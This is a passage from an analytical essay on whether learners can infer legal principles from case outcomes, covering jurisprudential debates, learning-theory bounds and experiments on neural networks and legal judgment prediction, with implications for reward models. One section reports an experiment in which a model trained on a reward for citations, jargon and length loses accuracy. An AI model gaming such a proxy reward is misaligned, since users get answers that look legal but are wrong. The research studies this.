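A longer list of decisions can create a different difficulty. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court had to decide whether a car manufacturer was liable when a wooden wheel collapsed and injured a driver who had bought the car from a dealer. Alexander gives the products involved in the earlier decisions, which look much like a small training set:

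| Maker liable to people who had not bought from it | Maker not liable to them |
|---|---|
| Coffee urn | Horse-drawn carriage |
| Bottle of hair wash | Circular saw |
| Bottle of aerated soda | Oil lamp |
| Poison labelled as medicine | Steam boiler |
| Scaffold | Soldering lamp |

Judge Benjamin Cardozo held the manufacturer liable, on the principle that a maker must take care with any product that is reasonably certain to endanger people if negligently made. The principle fits the left-hand column well but seems to give the wrong result for steam boilers, since they can explode. Cardozo explained the boiler case partly by noting that the buyer had tested the boiler himself. A learner given only the product names and the results could not have found that explanation, because the data don't mention the buyer's test.

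### Alexander and Kress against legal principles

Alexander and Ken Kress took the problem much further in "Against Legal Principles" (1995), arguing that legal principles don't exist, or that judges should do without them if they do. They mainly criticized Dworkin's later work, which defines legal principles as those that best justify the settled law. Under this definition, a principle must first fit enough of the past decisions, and the law's principle is the morally best of those that fit.

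Their core argument, as Perry (1997), in *Two Models of Legal Principles*, reports it, goes roughly as follows:

1. Some settled decisions are morally wrong.
2. Principles that justify those decisions along with the others must differ from correct moral principles.
3. Legal rules have an official wording and so give fairly clear guidance. Legal principles have no official wording, and people dispute their weights.
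4. Correct moral principles are also hard to apply, but they are at least correct. Legal principles lack this virtue as well.
5. Judges should therefore use legal rules for clear guidance and moral principles for moral correctness, and should leave legal principles out.

The argument from fit bears more directly on learning. Suppose we add one exception to the correct moral principles for each past mistake. The result fits every decision on record and gives the morally right verdict in every other case. No rival that fits the record can be morally better, so this principle wins by Dworkin's own test. But the exceptions apply only to cases that are already over. A judge who follows this "legal" principle will, in Alexander's words, "act on correct moral principles except in past cases of moral error", so from now on she will do what morality requires, and past decisions will not constrain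 her.

This construction has the same form as grue: "decide as the court did if the case is on record, and otherwise as morality requires" parallels "green if examined before the date, and otherwise blue". A programmer might call it a lookup table with a default. Even fitting past decisions perfectly does not limit future ones, unless something prevents the learner from writing an exception for each awkward case. Alexander and Kress use correct morality as the default. An AI system's default would be whatever its design and earlier training supplied, which may not be morally correct.

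Alexander illustrates the core argument with an analogy. A zoologist takes over a project to sort animals into fish and mammals, and has to accept her predecessor's work as authoritative. The predecessor listed the flounder, mackerel, whale shark, whale and porpoise as fish, and the elephant, bat, kangaroo and pig as mammals. Alexander says she can only classify a seal arbitrarily, because her predecessor's mistakes have destroyed the principle she needs. He adds that her answers about seals, otters and beavers will probably depend on the order in which she considers them.

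But the predecessor's list follows a simple pattern. Everything called a fish lives entirely in water, and nothing called a mammal does. Alexander is right that the list is a bad guide to zoology, but it is quite a good guide to how the predecessor classifies animals. Someone could use it to predict with confidence that the predecessor would call a dolphin a fish, though a seal would be a borderline case because it comes ashore to breed.

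The distinction matters for preference datasets because their users usually want to know what people value, not what would justify everything people have chosen. Alexander himself accepts that past moral errors are harmless in a factual inquiry, such as one into what a legislature intended. The inquirer has to explain the errors, not justify them. She can also use any other evidence she finds, and no piece of evidence is beyond question. So the core argument doesn't apply to learning what annotators value. The argument from fit is still a reason for caution, because a factual theory can also be made to fit a record by adding exceptions.

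### Perry's and Berman's replies

Perry thinks Alexander and Kress attacked only one account of legal principles. On the account he prefers for judge-made law, principles come before rules, and a common-law rule summarises what the balance of principles seemed to require in a type of case. A later court must presume that the reasoning in an earlier decision was correct. It can revise that reasoning only if its confidence that the earlier court was wrong exceeds a threshold. The threshold might be higher for an old precedent that has survived many challenges, or in contract law, where people plan around the rules. It would be lower for small changes, or where the existing rule seems very unjust. Perry says legal principles are just moral principles that courts have relied on and that have become "entrenched" in this way.

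This gives him a strong reply to the core argument. A judge should follow the correct principles if she can see which they are. But in hard cases she has to choose between several plausible views without knowing which is right, so advising her to use the correct one doesn't help. Giving some weight to what earlier judges thought is a reasonable response to this uncertainty, and it also makes the law more stable.

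Perry also answers the argument from fit. Alexander and Kress hold that what counts as equal treatment depends on the correct moral theory, so equality can't require a court to depart from that theory. Alexander adds that executing one innocent person creates no reason to execute a second. Perry agrees that equality depends on a moral theory, but observes that "correct morality plus an exception for each past mistake" could not be the correct theory, and so offers no plausible idea of equality. A court that keeps to an earlier court's plausible principles has a reasonable chance of treating past and present litigants as equals, while a court that abandons them can be certain that it is treating the two inconsistently. The threshold deals with Alexander's example, since a court could hardly doubt that executing the first innocent person was wrong.

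Alexander and Kress also say that courts can protect people who relied on past decisions without invoking legal principles. Perry replies that reliance is reasonable only if courts have already said they will follow precedent, so protecting reliance can't replace a practice of following precedent. He answers the objection that mistaken principles have no true weights by saying that every moral theory, including the correct one, assigns only rough weights.

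This seems persuasive as an account of how judges should treat earlier opinions. It offers less to a learner that has only outcomes, because Perry's presumption protects the reasoning in earlier cases. He does allow a court to keep a set of results and find better reasons for them, and he thinks *MacPherson* and *Donoghue* did this. But the judges in those cases could read the earlier opinions and draw on their own moral views.

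In *For Legal Principles*, Berman (2017) concedes more. He is willing to grant that legal principles can't morally justify the law, the role Dworkin gave them, but he denies that this shows they don't exist. On his account, principles are facts about what a legal community does, much like the fact that people in some countries greet each other by bowing.

Berman develops the idea in *How Practices Make Principles and How Principles Make Rules* (2024). A principle becomes part of the law when judges and other officials rely on it in their decisions, and it becomes more secure as later decisions build on the earlier ones. Officials don't have to agree on the principle. American judges have long disagreed over whether equality forbids the state from classifying people by race at all or from keeping racial groups in a subordinate position. Berman counts both as principles of American law because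 courts have used both to justify rulings.

Alexander and Kress objected that nobody can establish a principle's weight by agreement. Berman replies that a principle gets its weight from conflicts with other principles. If one of the two equality principles reliably wins when they clash, and other considerations are about even, it is the weightier one for now. The weights are rough, more like "slight" or "very weighty" than 0.68, and they change over time.

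Another objection was that a principle's weight varies with context, so a full account would need a separate weight for every conceivable case. Berman answers by distinguishing weight from activation, the degree to which the facts of a case engage a principle. A planet's mass stays the same while its pull on an object varies with distance. Similarly, a principle of respecting long-standing practice can have a constant weight but exert more force when the practice is older. Adding up these forces gives the legal result. Berman thinks simple addition is the likely default in a legal system, partly because people have to be able to reason from the principles to the result.

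If Berman is right, the structure of law makes it easier to learn. A learner could ignore the vast majority of the 2^1024 rules, because no community could reason with them. It could also estimate the principles' weights from cases where they conflict, provided that those cases involved the principles to different degrees. But Berman's evidence includes what officials say when they invoke a principle, and he accepts that some legal questions, possibly many, will have no determinate answer.

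The dispute continues. Alexander (2008), in *Legal Objectivity and the Illusion of Legal Principles*, denies that any norm can play the role Dworkin gives to principles, and Alexander (2023), in *In Defense of the Standard Picture*, names Berman's account among those he rejects. Kress (1999), in *Coherentist Methodology is Morally Better Than Either its Proponents Or its Critics Think*, questions a premise that both sides had mostly accepted, writing that he knows of no persuasive argument that legal principles must fit the settled law closely. With a looser fit, at least as a first approximation, judges with good moral judgment would do justice more often and judges with poor judgment would do so less often. A learner faces the same trade-off, because the more past decisions it is allowed to dismiss as errors, the more its verdicts depend on its prior.

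### What precedents do settle

The philosopher John Horty's model, which builds on work by Grant Lamond, shows exactly how much a set of precedents determines under only modest assumptions. It describes each case by factors, each of which always favours the same side. The court decides for one side and gives as its reason one or more of the factors in that side's favour. The decision establishes that this reason outweighs all the loser's factors in the case combined. Later courts may decide as they like, as long as they don't contradict the rankings established so far.

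Here are two invented cases. In both, someone deliberately kills a grandfather whose valid will names the killer as heir.

- In the first case, the heir killed for the money. The court disinherits him because the killing was deliberate. A deliberate killing therefore outweighs a valid will.
- In the second case, the grandfather had abused the heir for years, and she did not kill for money. The court lets her inherit because of the abuse. Abuse therefore outweighs a deliberate killing.

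These decisions settle three of the four possible combinations:

| | No abuse | Abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Killed for money | Disinherited (first case) | Open |
| Did not kill for money | Disinherited (follows from the first court's reason) | Inherits (second case) |

The two precedents don't determine what should happen to an heir who suffered abuse and also killed for money. Without contradicting them, a court could rule that a deliberate killing for money outweighs both the will and the abuse, or that the abuse outweighs both the deliberateness and the motive. But the precedents do limit the reasons a court can give. To disinherit this heir, it would have to cite the money as well as the deliberateness, because the court in the second case ranked abuse above deliberateness alone.

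The court's stated reason settles the bottom-left cell. The first heir killed for money, so the outcome alone doesn't establish whether that motive was essential. But the court cited only the deliberate killing, so its ruling also covers heirs who kill deliberately from other motives. A learner that had only the outcomes would have two open cells instead of one.

In general, a precedent settles a new case if the new case contains every factor in the court's reason and no new factor favoring the side that lost. In *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, Prakken derives tests of this kind, which compare the relevant differences between a precedent and a new case. He also covers models in which facts come in degrees, such as a person's age.

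The result is a partial ordering of reasons, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. A model that gives each factor a numerical weight also ranks the pairs that the precedents leave unranked. Suppose a deliberate killing weighs 2, the will 1 and the abuse 3. If killing for money weighs 3, the heir in the open case loses by 5 to 4. If it weighs 1, she wins by 4 to 3. Both sets of weights agree with both precedents and with the reasons given. A learner that fits weights will still produce a verdict, and a user who sees only the verdict can't tell that the precedents left the case open.

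The first court to face the open case will settle it for later courts. Two legal systems could start with the same precedents, receive the same cases in a different order, and end up with different law, even if every judge followed the rules. Kress had similarly argued that under coherence theories of law, the outcome can depend on the order of decisions.

### When a few hundred cases are enough

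Learning theory provides the best general argument that a learner can infer a general principle from a finite set of decisions. It shows that the learner needs surprisingly few examples if it can restrict the rules it considers.

Suppose the true rule is one of a finite set of rules, H, and the learner picks any rule in H that fits m randomly drawn cases. Call a rule bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with one random case with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m cases with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If H contains |H| rules, the probability that any bad rule survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, the learner needs:

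m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

"Occam's Razor" (Blumer et al., 1987) gives a result of this kind. The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules, so a learner can discard an enormous number of rules with a modest number of cases. The table shows how many cases are needed with ten yes-or-no facts when the learner wants to be 95 per cent sure of a rule that is right at least 95 per cent of the time.

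| Kind of rule the learner considers | Number of rules | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One fact decides | 20 | 120 |
| All the facts on some list must be present or absent | 3^10 = 59,049 | 280 |
| Facts have weights, and the total must pass a threshold | Fewer than 2^100 | 1,450 |
| Any rule at all | 2^1024 | 14,300 |

The second row has 3^10 rules because each fact can be required, forbidden or irrelevant. Many statutory rules look like this, and 280 cases would be enough to learn one. The third row is closer to legal principles as Berman describes them. Learning one takes more data than learning a simple rule, but only about a tenth of what an unrestricted learner needs. If all 1,024 patterns were equally common, the 14,300 random cases in the last row would almost certainly include every pattern, so the learner could look up the answers and would hardly have to learn anything.

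The advantage of a restricted set grows with the number of facts. Each additional fact adds about 22 cases to the number required in the second row and roughly doubles the number required in the last row.

People seem to restrict the possibilities in much this way. In "Rational Learners and Moral Rules", Shaun Nichols and colleagues (2016) asked why people tend to think that moral rules forbid causing a bad outcome but don't equally forbid letting it happen. Children rarely hear anyone explain the difference, but the researchers argued that children could infer it from the examples they meet. If a rule also forbade letting the outcome happen, adults should sometimes point out violations of that kind. When all the violations they point out involve somebody causing the outcome, the narrower rule becomes more likely.

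Evidence for a narrow rule can accumulate quickly. Suppose a narrow rule forbids four kinds of act, a wide rule forbids those four and four more, and each example of a violation is equally likely to be any of the forbidden kinds. Three examples that all fall under the narrow rule are then eight (2^3) times as probable if the narrow rule is true than if the wide one is. In the experiments, adults who saw a few violations of an unfamiliar rule drew roughly the conclusions that follow from this reasoning.

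The inference depends on how the examples were selected. A parent corrects whatever misbehaviour occurs, so the absence of a certain kind of correction is informative. But courts hear only the disputes that people bring to them. If no court has disinherited someone for failing to call a doctor, that may be because the law permits such people to inherit, or because nobody has thought to sue one.

### Whether there must be a pattern

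Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) made a more general argument in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns". People learn words such as "right" from a finite number of examples, then apply them to new acts in ways that others understand and largely accept. If right acts had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms, this ability would be a mystery. So, they conclude, there must be a pattern, which people pick up when they master the word.

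Their opponents were moral particularists, who doubt that morality consists of general principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, argues that the same consideration can count for an act in one situation and against it in another. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. If legal factors behave like this, Horty is wrong to assume in his model that each factor always favours the same side. The grandfather's abuse might excuse the killing in one case but be evidence in another that the heir had planned it for years.

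Particularists answer that learning a word doesn't require learning a principle, just as we learn to recognise faces and to find things funny without principles for either. Someone may judge new cases by their resemblance to familiar ones, without a formula that covers them all. Or the pattern may be visible only to people who already share certain concerns, so that nobody could describe it in neutral terms.

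Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reasonably reply that resemblance is itself a pattern, since a finite brain that sorts acts into right and wrong must be responding to some regularity. But their argument shows only that humans can pick up some pattern from the examples they get. That pattern may be too complicated to state, and a learner with a different sense of similarity might extend the same examples differently, since "green" and "grue" are both patterns. The practical question is whether a particular learner shares enough of our sense of similarity, which researchers can test but can't settle by arguing about patterns in general.

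### Where the guarantee stops

The bound of 280 cases relies on three assumptions. The first is that the true rule is among the rules the learner considers. If the court weighs considerations and the learner looks only for lists of necessary facts, it may have no correct rule to choose. The same is true if the ten recorded facts leave out something that matters, as the list of products in *MacPherson* did.

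The second is that every recorded decision is correct. Without the first two assumptions, a learner can still pick the rule with the fewest errors, but it needs much more data. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,900 cases are enough to be 95 per cent sure that, for every rule of the second kind, the error rate on the recorded cases is within five percentage points of the true error rate. The best available rule might still have a high error rate.

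The third assumption is that future cases come from the same source as past ones. Law systematically violates it. Parties usually settle disputes when the outcome is obvious, so the disputes that reach a court tend to be close. George Priest and Benjamin Klein made this argument in 1984, and warned against treating litigated cases as a representative sample of all disputes. People also change their behaviour in response to decisions. After *MacPherson*, manufacturers had reason to buy insurance and inspect their wheels, and the next accidents to reach the courts would have been different.

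Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers average accuracy and may not extend to the important cases. A rule that is right 95 per cent of the time can be wrong about every case of a kind that makes up 1 per cent of the total. Suppose a learner is trained on thousands of inheritance disputes that involved no killing and in which the court always enforced the valid will. The rule "enforce every valid will" fits all of them and would keep predicting correctly for years. In *Riggs*, the learner would reach the same result as Judge Gray and give Elmer the farm. It might, like Gray, give the maxim against profiting from wrongdoing too little weight to change the outcome, or it might not represent the maxim at all because the training cases never required it.

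## Experiments in learning law from case outcomes

Researchers can look for gaps like this one by writing a legal rule, generating cases from it, and training a learner on the facts and verdicts alone. Because they know the rule, they can check which parts the learner has picked up.

The data in these experiments are case outcomes, not pairwise comparisons. Each record gives the facts of one case and its verdict, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit. But we can treat a verdict as a preference between two fixed answers, "pay" and "refuse". The Bradley–Terry loss then becomes the standard loss for training a yes-or-no classifier, and the gap between the two answers' scores becomes the classifier's output. So if a classifier can fit verdicts well without learning the reasons for them, a reward model can do the same with comparisons.

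Learning from generated verdicts is easier than learning from annotators' judgments, because the verdicts are always correct and follow from a single rule, whereas annotators make mistakes and disagree. But the networks in the artificial experiments had a harder task in another respect, because they started with no knowledge of law or language, whereas a reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model.

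### A benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, asked whether a neural network that learned only from decided cases would find an acceptable rationale. He invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A claimant qualified only by meeting all six conditions:

1. The claimant has reached pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
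2. The claimant has paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The claimant lives within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond it if the patient is an out-patient.

Twelve facts determine whether someone meets these conditions. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones, so the network received 64 inputs per case. His training set had 2,400 cases, and in half of them the claimant qualified. The other 1,200 formed six groups of 200, one for each condition. Every claimant in a group failed that group's condition, and the other facts were random, so most of these claimants failed several conditions.

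He trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers between input and output, and tested them on 2,000 new cases generated in the same way. The networks got 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent of the cases right.

Then he varied one condition at a time while keeping the other five satisfied. All three networks treated the distance condition as though every claimant met it. Two of them did the same with age, so they would have paid the benefit to a small child. The network with three hidden layers was the least accurate of the three. It did respond to age and sex, but it accepted people who were far too young and set the qualifying ages for men and women 15 years apart instead of five.

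The networks could score so well because a claimant who fails one condition has usually failed another. Bench-Capon's calculation assumes, for simplicity, that a claimant from one group has a 50 per cent chance of failing each of the other conditions. A learner that applies four conditions perfectly and ignores the other two makes no mistakes about the 800 claimants in the groups for those four conditions. Of the 400 in the other two groups, it wrongly accepts only those who happen to meet all four, which is one in sixteen, or 25 people. It therefore decides 2,375 of the 2,400 cases correctly, or 99 per cent.

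The same reasoning gives the other rows of this table. The last column shows what would happen if every unsuccessful claimant failed exactly one condition.

| Conditions the learner knows | Claimants wrongly accepted | Accuracy on ordinary cases | Accuracy if each refusal has only one ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 200 | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 25 | 99.0% | 83.3% |
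| 5 | 6 | 99.7% | 91.7% |

When Bench-Capon tested his networks on cases with a single ground for refusal, their accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 per cent. That is closer to the figure for three known conditions than to the figure for four, so the networks had probably learned some of the other conditions imperfectly too.

The 50 per cent assumption is, if anything, conservative. If a coin toss decides whether each year's contribution was paid, a random claimant fails the contribution condition 81 per cent of the time. A learner can then ignore other conditions with even less loss of accuracy.

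### Cases that turn on one condition

Bench-Capon next retrained the networks on 2,400 cases in which every unsuccessful claimant failed exactly one condition. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80 per cent in training. The other two scored 99.25 and 99.00 per cent on the ordinary test, about the same as before, and now scored about 98 per cent on cases with a single ground for refusal.

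The networks' rationale was also better, though still imperfect. In the version he describes, women qualified from about age 45 and men from about 50. Both ages were 15 years too low, but the gap between them was correct. The network also distinguished in-patients from out-patients, though for out-patients it put the distance at which eligibility changed at around 40 miles instead of 50.

The new cases helped because a network that did not use one of the conditions would make more errors on them, and training adjusts a network in response to its errors. A network that does not use distance makes very few errors on ordinary cases, since nearly everyone who fails the distance condition also fails another. In the new training set, the same network would wrongly accept 200 people.

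However, building a case that fails exactly one condition requires knowing the other five. Bench-Capon knew them because he had written the rule, but a researcher working from real decisions would not know whether they resembled the first training set or the second. The test scores would not help, because each network did well on cases like the ones in its training set, and so, as Bench-Capon put it, "success is no guide as to the correctness of the rationale".

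Bench-Capon considered whether real claims might resemble the second set. People with no hope of getting a benefit are unlikely to apply for it, so unsuccessful applicants may tend to fail only one or two conditions, and only narrowly. The same kind of selection makes litigated disputes unrepresentative, but here it would help the learner, because close cases show where a rule's boundaries are. He thought the argument plausible but inconclusive, since it assumes that applicants understand the conditions.

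### Twenty times as much data

A set of 2,400 cases is small by modern standards, so the networks might simply have needed more data. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with current software and tried 50,000 cases. They added two tests, one for the condition on age and sex and one for the condition on distance and type of patient. In each test, claimants met every condition except possibly the one being tested. A network that accepted everyone would score 42.5 per cent on the first test and 50 per cent on the second.

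The table gives their results for networks with one hidden layer, averaged over 50 runs. The second column gives a rough estimate of how many training cases were decided by distance alone, meaning that the claimant met the other five conditions and failed that one. The estimate is calculated from the ranges they used to generate the facts.

| Training cases | Turning on distance alone | Ordinary test | Age test | Distance test |
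|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 1 | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 22 | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 with one ground for refusal | 200 | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 with one ground for refusal | 4,170 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Using twenty times as many ordinary cases helped, but using 2,400 well-chosen cases helped much more. The estimates suggest this is because an ordinary set of 2,400 cases contains only about one case from which a network could learn that distance matters on its own. Performance on the distance test rises with the number of such cases, regardless of the dataset's total size.

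At both sizes, the networks trained on ordinary cases scored slightly higher on the ordinary test but had the worse rationale, so anyone who used that test to choose between networks would have picked the one with the worse rationale. This is consistent with the Occam bound, which limits only a learner's average error.

The networks were able to represent the two conditions. When Steging and colleagues reduced the rule to age and distance and removed the irrelevant facts, networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases scored about 98 per cent or more on both dedicated tests.

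Researchers have also looked inside networks directly, instead of relying on special tests. Bench-Capon had found that the raw weights did not show that sex mattered more than some of the irrelevant facts. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij tried two modern tools, SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributes to a network's output. For networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP revealed a problem because sex and type of patient were missing from the list of influential facts. For networks trained on 50,000, it ranked distance and type of patient as influential, although these networks got more than a third of the distance test wrong. The tools can show that a network uses a fact, but the network may still be using it incorrectly.

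### Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues also tested a real legal rule. Under two articles of the Dutch civil code, a person must repair damage caused by a wrongful act. Among other conditions, the act must be unlawful and attributable to the person, whether through fault, by statute or by common opinion. The researchers represented the law with ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. The duty applies in 112 of them.

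Networks trained on a large sample that covered all the possible cases scored at or very near 100 per cent, but the researchers note that a lookup table would have done as well. Networks trained on 500 cases, covering about a third of the possibilities, still scored 98 to 99 per cent on ordinary test cases, but they largely ignored imputability. When the act was not imputable to the defendant but everything else pointed to liability, they usually predicted liability.

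Steging and colleagues put the rate of this mistake at 87.5 per cent. Only one in eight cases in the dedicated test involved an act that was not imputable, so the accuracy of 91 to 94 per cent on that test implies a lower rate, between about half and three quarters. At either rate, a defendant with a good defence would often have lost.

The small number of decisive cases seems to explain this result too. Only 16 of the 912 cases without a duty to repair are decided by imputability alone. A training set of 500 cases, half of them without the duty, would include about four such cases. A network that ignored imputability would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on the ordinary test.

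The benefit and the Dutch articles are both legal rules, so these experiments don't show how well a network would learn legal principles. Norms not written in any statute may well be harder to find, even when the data include more than outcomes. In *Legal Rule Induction*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave language models sets of five to ten Chinese judgments that included the courts' analysis. One of the better models found 75 per cent of the rules written in statutes but only 43 per cent of the unwritten ones.

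### What a real verdict records

Researchers who use real court decisions cannot generate the cases or be sure which verdicts are right, and even the case labels can be misleading. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, checked an earlier dataset of decisions by the European Court of Human Rights. The Court had actually found no violation in only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation". In most of the others, it had declared the complaint inadmissible without deciding whether anyone's rights had been violated. A learner could do well on such data by recognising inadmissible complaints.

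A verdict can also depend on which judges heard the case. The European Court usually sits in Chambers of seven judges, and a Grand Chamber of 17 has the final word in a few cases. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) compared nine ways of using Chamber verdicts to predict the Grand Chamber's decisions on the right to a fair trial. The models' scores are correlations, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Models that treated Chamber verdicts as correct scored 14 on new Chamber cases and −5 on Grand Chamber cases. Models trained only on Grand Chamber cases scored 0 and 19, respectively.

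All of these scores are poor, and the Grand Chamber test had only 34 cases, so the exact figures mean little. But they illustrate that a researcher has to choose, before training starts, how to treat Chamber verdicts that were never reviewed. We don't know what the Grand Chamber would have decided in those cases, and every method of filling the gap relies on an assumption that nobody can check. The same is true of disputes that the parties settled.

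### Giveaway phrases in employment cases

Judges usually write up the facts after deciding the case, so the wording of a judgment can reveal its outcome. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria et al., 2026) measured how much this matters in the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal claims.

The study used 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. For each claim, a model was given a few words describing it and a short summary of the facts, and predicted a win, a loss or some other outcome. A language model had labelled the outcomes of the training claims, and human experts labelled those of the 1,128 test claims. The summaries were meant to leave out the result, but the experts found hints of it in about a quarter of the test claims.

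The main model simply gave a weight to each of 5,000 three-word phrases. Watson and colleagues used a language model to pick out 200 phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to", and trained or tested the main model with and without them. The scores below are out of 100 and count the three kinds of outcome equally.

| Phrases available to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.27 |
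| Only the 200 giveaway phrases | 56.07 |
| All in training, giveaways removed from the test | 60.85 |
| Giveaways removed from both training and test | 61.62 |
| Human experts with the same summaries | About 51 |

The model predicted outcomes better using only the giveaway phrases than two specialists in employment law who had the same summaries. So beating experts at prediction is no evidence of better legal reasoning. But the model's score fell by less than one point when it was never given those phrases, which suggests that the summaries contain other useful information.

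Both findings depend on the list of 200 phrases, which is rough. Two lawyers checked a sample of 30 phrases, and the language model's classifications matched one lawyer's on 67 per cent and the other's on only 53 per cent. The list also includes "unauthorised deduction from", which looks like part of the name of a common claim about unpaid wages. A lawyer would know before the hearing that a client was making such a claim, so it seems a legitimate basis for a prediction. Removing the 200 phrases probably left other giveaways in the text.

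More importantly, the last row of model results doesn't show that the retrained model based its predictions on legally relevant reasons. It could have learned that some kinds of claim succeed more often than others, which would help it predict outcomes but wouldn't explain why any particular claimant should win. Watson and colleagues had no known rule to test the model against, so they could remove suspected shortcuts but could not check what the model learned in their place.

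### Comparing a model's reasons with a lawyer's

Namazov and colleagues tried to examine directly why a model made its predictions. They built a new dataset of European Court cases with corrected labels, and trained LEGAL-BERT, a language model specialised in legal text, on 1,573 cases with a violation and the same number without. The model reached an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. They then used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract the fragments of text that seemed to matter most to its predictions.

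They chose ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five on fair trials and five on private and family life. One legal expert read the facts and marked the passages that supported that finding. A second expert saw only these passages or the fragments from ISR or MaRC, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. The fragments from ISR failed both tests in nine of the ten cases and those from MaRC in seven, while the first expert's passages did far better.

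This could mean that the model's reasons were bad, or that the methods described them badly. Many of the fragments were nonsense, such as "000 . 8 . on 28". On one measure of how well the fragments alone reproduced the model's confidence, ISR scored 0.28, barely above the 0.25 for random fragments. MaRC scored 0.61, so its failures are better evidence about the model than ISR's. But the study used only ten cases and one judge, so it mainly shows how hard it is to find out why such a model reaches its verdicts.

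*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives further evidence that models of this court learn to rely on legally irrelevant information, and that researchers can partly correct this. An expert identified information that helped predict outcomes but had no legal relevance. When the researchers trained models not to rely on it, the grounds for their predictions came closer to those of experts. Here too, the correction came from someone who already knew which facts should count.

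### Rewarding the look of legal writing

A shortcut can do more damage when developers use the learned score to train another system. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately caused this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, with a reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, the model's accuracy fell from 50 to 7 per cent, almost entirely because the share of its answers in the required form fell from 90 to 11 per cent.

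The set-up may explain much of this. Sahoo and Shenk cut off responses after 256 tokens (short pieces of text), and the model had to put its answer at the end. The reward favoured responses longer than this limit, so the answer was often lost. They can't yet separate the effect of the limit from a learned tendency to avoid answering. They also wrote the reward by hand, so the experiment shows what can happen if a reward model learns only the look of legal writing, but not how likely that is.

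### How far better cases help

Read most favourably, these experiments show that a learner fails less as the data improve. The best evidence for this comes from *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, in which Steging, Renooij and Verheij generated cases from an expert-designed model of the right to a fair trial. The model has 32 yes-or-no factors grouped into five issues, and the Court finds a violation only if all five issues support one.

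With 5,000 ordinary training cases, the networks scored 99.5 on ordinary test cases, measured on the same scale as in the European Court study of Chamber verdicts. They scored 93 and 95 on dedicated tests of the two most complex issues. As the training set grew from 10 to 40,000 cases, the scores on the dedicated tests rose along with ordinary accuracy. Training on 5,000 cases in which each case without a violation failed on only one issue raised these two scores to 98 and 99 and slightly improved ordinary accuracy. Well-chosen cases helped most when there were few of them, and they still helped when the researchers flipped a moderate share of the facts or deleted some.

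So the failures are not a fixed limit on what networks can learn from outcomes. But the researchers used the experts' model to choose the better cases, and they acknowledge that anyone with such a model could apply it directly and get better verdicts than the network's. The method is more useful when people know some of the considerations and want to check that a learner has picked them up, though it can't reveal a consideration that nobody has thought to test.

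We can get decisive cases without knowing the rule if someone can answer our questions. Suppose we know one person who qualifies for Bench-Capon's benefit, a woman of 70 with all five contributions whose husband is an in-patient nearby. We could change her 64 facts one at a time, by a large amount, and ask for a verdict each time. The answers would show that age, marriage, absence, capital, distance and type of patient all matter, including both conditions that the original networks missed.

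They would not show that sex matters, because a man of 70 also qualifies, or that contributions matter, because four out of five are enough. To discover that these facts matter, we would have to start from other people or change several facts at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of facts changed.

Annotators will answer hypothetical questions, which courts generally won't, so a developer could collect comparisons in which only one fact changes. The developer would probably learn more from these than from a much larger number of ordinary comparisons. But a conversation doesn't come with a list of 64 facts, so somebody has to think of which changes are worth making. If every inheritance question in a dataset concerned a grandfather who died in his sleep, no comparison would test whether the cause of death matters until someone thought to add a case in which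 he was poisoned.

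## Experiments in reading principles out of preference datasets

In the experiments on legal cases, researchers could check a learner against a known rule or a published judgment. Preference datasets usually have neither, but several groups have still tried to infer the principles behind the choices. They can only find principles on which the available responses differed, so what they find depends on which responses were compared.

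### What the comparisons can reveal

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) audited HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Five researchers drew up a classification of human values from philosophy journals and used it to label 6,501 texts that annotators had chosen or rejected.

| Value | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Seeking information for a particular purpose | 37.0% |
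| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

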